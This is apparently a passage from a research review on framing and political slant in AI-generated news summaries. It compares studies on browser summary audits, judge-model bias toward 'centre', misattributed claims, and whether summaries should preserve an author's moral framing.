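The calibration limits scores to between 16.3 and 77.8 percent and shrinks a 10-point gap between two systems in the jury's votes to about 6 points. It is accurate only if the jury makes the same errors with every writer. If the jury sees framing more readily in GPT-4's more elaborate sentences than in BART's plain ones, a single correction for all systems won't remove that error. The expert labelled only summaries written by models, so the correction is untested on the human summaries that serve as the baseline.

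The larger, more fluent models produced framed summaries more often than the small ones, but within a model family the bigger versions tended to do so slightly less often, so size alone does not explain the high rates. Training on BBC summaries lowered the rate by 8 to 19 percentage points. Longer summaries were slightly more likely to be framed, so some of the gap between models and people may come from length.

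### Why both findings can be right

Xia and colleagues checked whether each summary leaned left or right compared with its article. Pastorino and Moosavi looked for any framing, whatever its direction, and compared AI summaries with human ones. AI summaries can therefore lean less than their articles and still be framed more often than human summaries.

A hypothetical article says the death tax is robbing grieving families of their farms. A browser summarizes it as "The estate tax poses a growing threat to family farms", while a person writes "The House will vote on Friday on repealing the estate tax." The audit could count the browser's sentence as softened because it is milder than the article. But the jury would probably still call that sentence framed, unlike the person's, because it presents the tax as a threat.

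A summary can also be framed without favouring either party. The summary that described South Africa as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat was framed, but a judge rating left or right slant would probably have labelled it neutral. The two studies also used different material. The audit covered commercial products from 2026 and many openly partisan articles, while the other study covered older systems and the BBC.

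The browser audit contains evidence that shortening a text can add framing. Of the articles in which GPT-5.2 found no fear, 11.7 percent had summaries in which it found some. On immigration, summaries added fear to 22 percent of the articles that had none and reduced it in only 17 percent of the articles that had some. The researchers read 70 articles for which all three summaries were more fearful than the original. In most cases, the summaries had dropped qualifications and stated a threat or criticism more directly. One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then described how it started. Its summaries gave the same facts but began with the fire breaking out, which made the danger more prominent.

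Summaries can also attribute claims to the wrong source. In a sample of 880 summary sentences, 51 attributed a statement or action to the wrong person or group. For example, one rights advocate had predicted that about 200 immigration agents would carry out dawn raids in Chicago, but a summary attributed the details to "rights advocates and local officials". This makes the advocate's claim appear to have official support, even though the sentence sounds no more partisan than the original.

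### Do summaries drift to the centre, or does the judge?

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models first labelled 12,000 news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right according to AllSides. Claude matched the AllSides label most often, 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often.

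The models then summarized another 1,000 articles, once faithfully and once each from the left, centre and right, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the political leaning of each summary. Only about 38 to 44 percent of the faithful summaries received the same label as their article. Across the prompts, Gemini labelled most of the mismatched texts as centrist. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards the centre and suggest that cautious safety training causes it. This explanation is untested because they did not compare the same model before and after such training.

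Gemini was also one of the nine models, and it had overused "centre" when labelling the original articles. Because the three labels were equally common, its kappa of 0.205 with the AllSides labels means it matched about 47 percent of them. It would therefore have matched only about 47 percent even if every summary had been an exact copy of its article. Most of the apparent drift comes from Gemini's disagreement with AllSides, and the summaries could account for only the remaining 3 to 9 percentage points. The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, since the two stages used different articles.

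The labels may be part of the problem. Park and Kim, who used the same collection, note that its labels describe outlets, not individual articles.

A better test would have the same judge label both the article and its summary, as in the browser audit. The results could still be misleading if the judge overuses "centre". It might label both a moderately conservative article and a neutral summary of it as centrist, so the test would miss the loss of slant. It might also label an article right-leaning and a slightly milder summary centrist, which would make a small change look like a complete loss of slant.

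The strongest models can write partisan summaries when asked. Gemini labelled 89 percent of GPT-5's deliberately left-leaning summaries as left, but only 61 percent of its deliberately right-leaning ones as right. The figures for Grok 4 were 95 and 83 percent. For each of the four smaller open models, Gemini labelled no more than 17 percent of the right-leaning summaries as right. Either the models write milder text when asked to lean right, or Gemini is worse at recognizing right-leaning text. We can't tell which, because Gemini was the only judge and there were no human raters.

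Trained classifiers also have trouble with short texts. *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used one to label articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. Summaries from six older systems got a different label from the article in more than half of cases. Human summaries did so just as often, in 57 percent of cases for a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 61 percent for a collection of BBC articles. In the BBC collection, 38 percent of human summaries were labelled right when the article was labelled left, and only 5 percent were labelled left when the article was labelled right.

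The classifier probably misjudged many of the short texts, since BBC writers are unlikely to have turned more than a third of their articles from left-wing to right-wing in one-sentence summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi used articles and human summaries from the same collection, but with a different labelling method.

Some earlier evidence suggests that summaries drift towards one party instead of the centre. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, had several well-known models summarize 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. The summaries consistently leaned towards the Democrats, by up to 9.5 percent on guns and 6.1 percent on health care on the study's scale. The models also shared much of their vocabulary, which suggests that some of the lean came from their default vocabulary.

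If a model shifts every article's wording towards slightly left of centre, conservative articles will lose more of their slant than liberal ones. Edge's results fit that pattern, but Chrome's and Comet's ideology scores do not.

### Is a neutral summary a faithful one?

Liu, Feng and colleagues argue that a faithful summary should keep the author's perspective as well as the facts. Telling models to do so made little difference in their tests, which used a classifier to check whether each summary had the same perspective as its article. On one collection, the share that matched rose from 52 to 54 percent for Vicuna, an early open model, and fell from 42 to 40 percent for Llama 2. Their own system, which repeatedly revised a draft until a classifier gave it the same label as the article, reached about 55 percent. Because the same kind of classifier guided the revisions and scored the results,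 even this modest gain may overstate how much of the perspective the system kept.

In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) tested the idea with human raters, focusing on moral framing, which presents actions as right or wrong. One article quoted advocacy groups' strong condemnation of an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but it would omit how strongly the groups felt and the journalist's choice to quote them at length.

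The researchers had Llama 3 70B summarize 60 articles with five prompts. Crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well the summaries preserved each one. Eight media experts rated whole summaries of 24 of the articles on the same scale.

| Instruction to the model | Moral words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the article | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
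| Preserve the moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words, then keep them | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep the words human annotators marked | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Keep the words a trained classifier marked | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

The experts rated every framing prompt significantly above the plain one. The crowd workers saw a smaller improvement, and only with the two prompts that supplied a list of words. Automatic scores for accuracy and overall quality hardly changed when the prompt included a list. Plain summaries therefore lose framing that readers can notice, and a prompt can restore some of it.

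The number of moral words a summary kept did not correlate significantly with its crowd rating. A summary can keep an article's strongest words without conveying the article's moral point.

Asking a model to keep a source's framing can also lead it to add framing the source doesn't have. The experts explained why they preferred one summary to another. When the prompt had Llama find the moral words itself, 23 percent of their remarks were complaints that it had added moral framing to neutral passages, compared with 3 percent for the plain prompt. A similar instruction in a search assistant could turn a mild report into a partisan answer.

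There is also a good argument for neutral summaries. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) notes that people who read only outlets on their own side encounter different facts and interpretations from everyone else. It also reports that AI rewriting can make readers more receptive to news from the other side when the model changes the ideological framing, but that changing only the surface language had no effect on human readers. If so, the rewriting most likely to help readers also departs furthest from what the author meant.

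Neutral wording can also hide a source's slant. Readers can tell from a partisan phrase such as "death tax" that the author has a side. If a browser replaces it with "estate tax" but keeps the author's one-sided selection of facts, the summary will look more balanced than it is. Xia and colleagues raise a related concern, citing the view that evaluative language makes journalists' perspectives more transparent.

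Attribution avoids much of this conflict, because a summary can report the author's argument and terms without adopting them. In the study of moral framing, quotations provided some of this attribution. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations, the plain summaries 1.2 and the classifier-guided summaries 3.4. Liscio and colleagues suggest another remedy, showing a summary that keeps the framing beside a neutral one.

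There is less reason to keep an author's framing when a model combines several articles, because there is no single perspective to preserve. The model has to represent each side fairly. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 models on sets of articles with different political leanings and found that mid-sized models were often fairer than larger ones. Prompts meant to reduce bias helped some models but not others. None of the methods they tried corrected the sentiment that summaries expressed towards the people and organizations they named.
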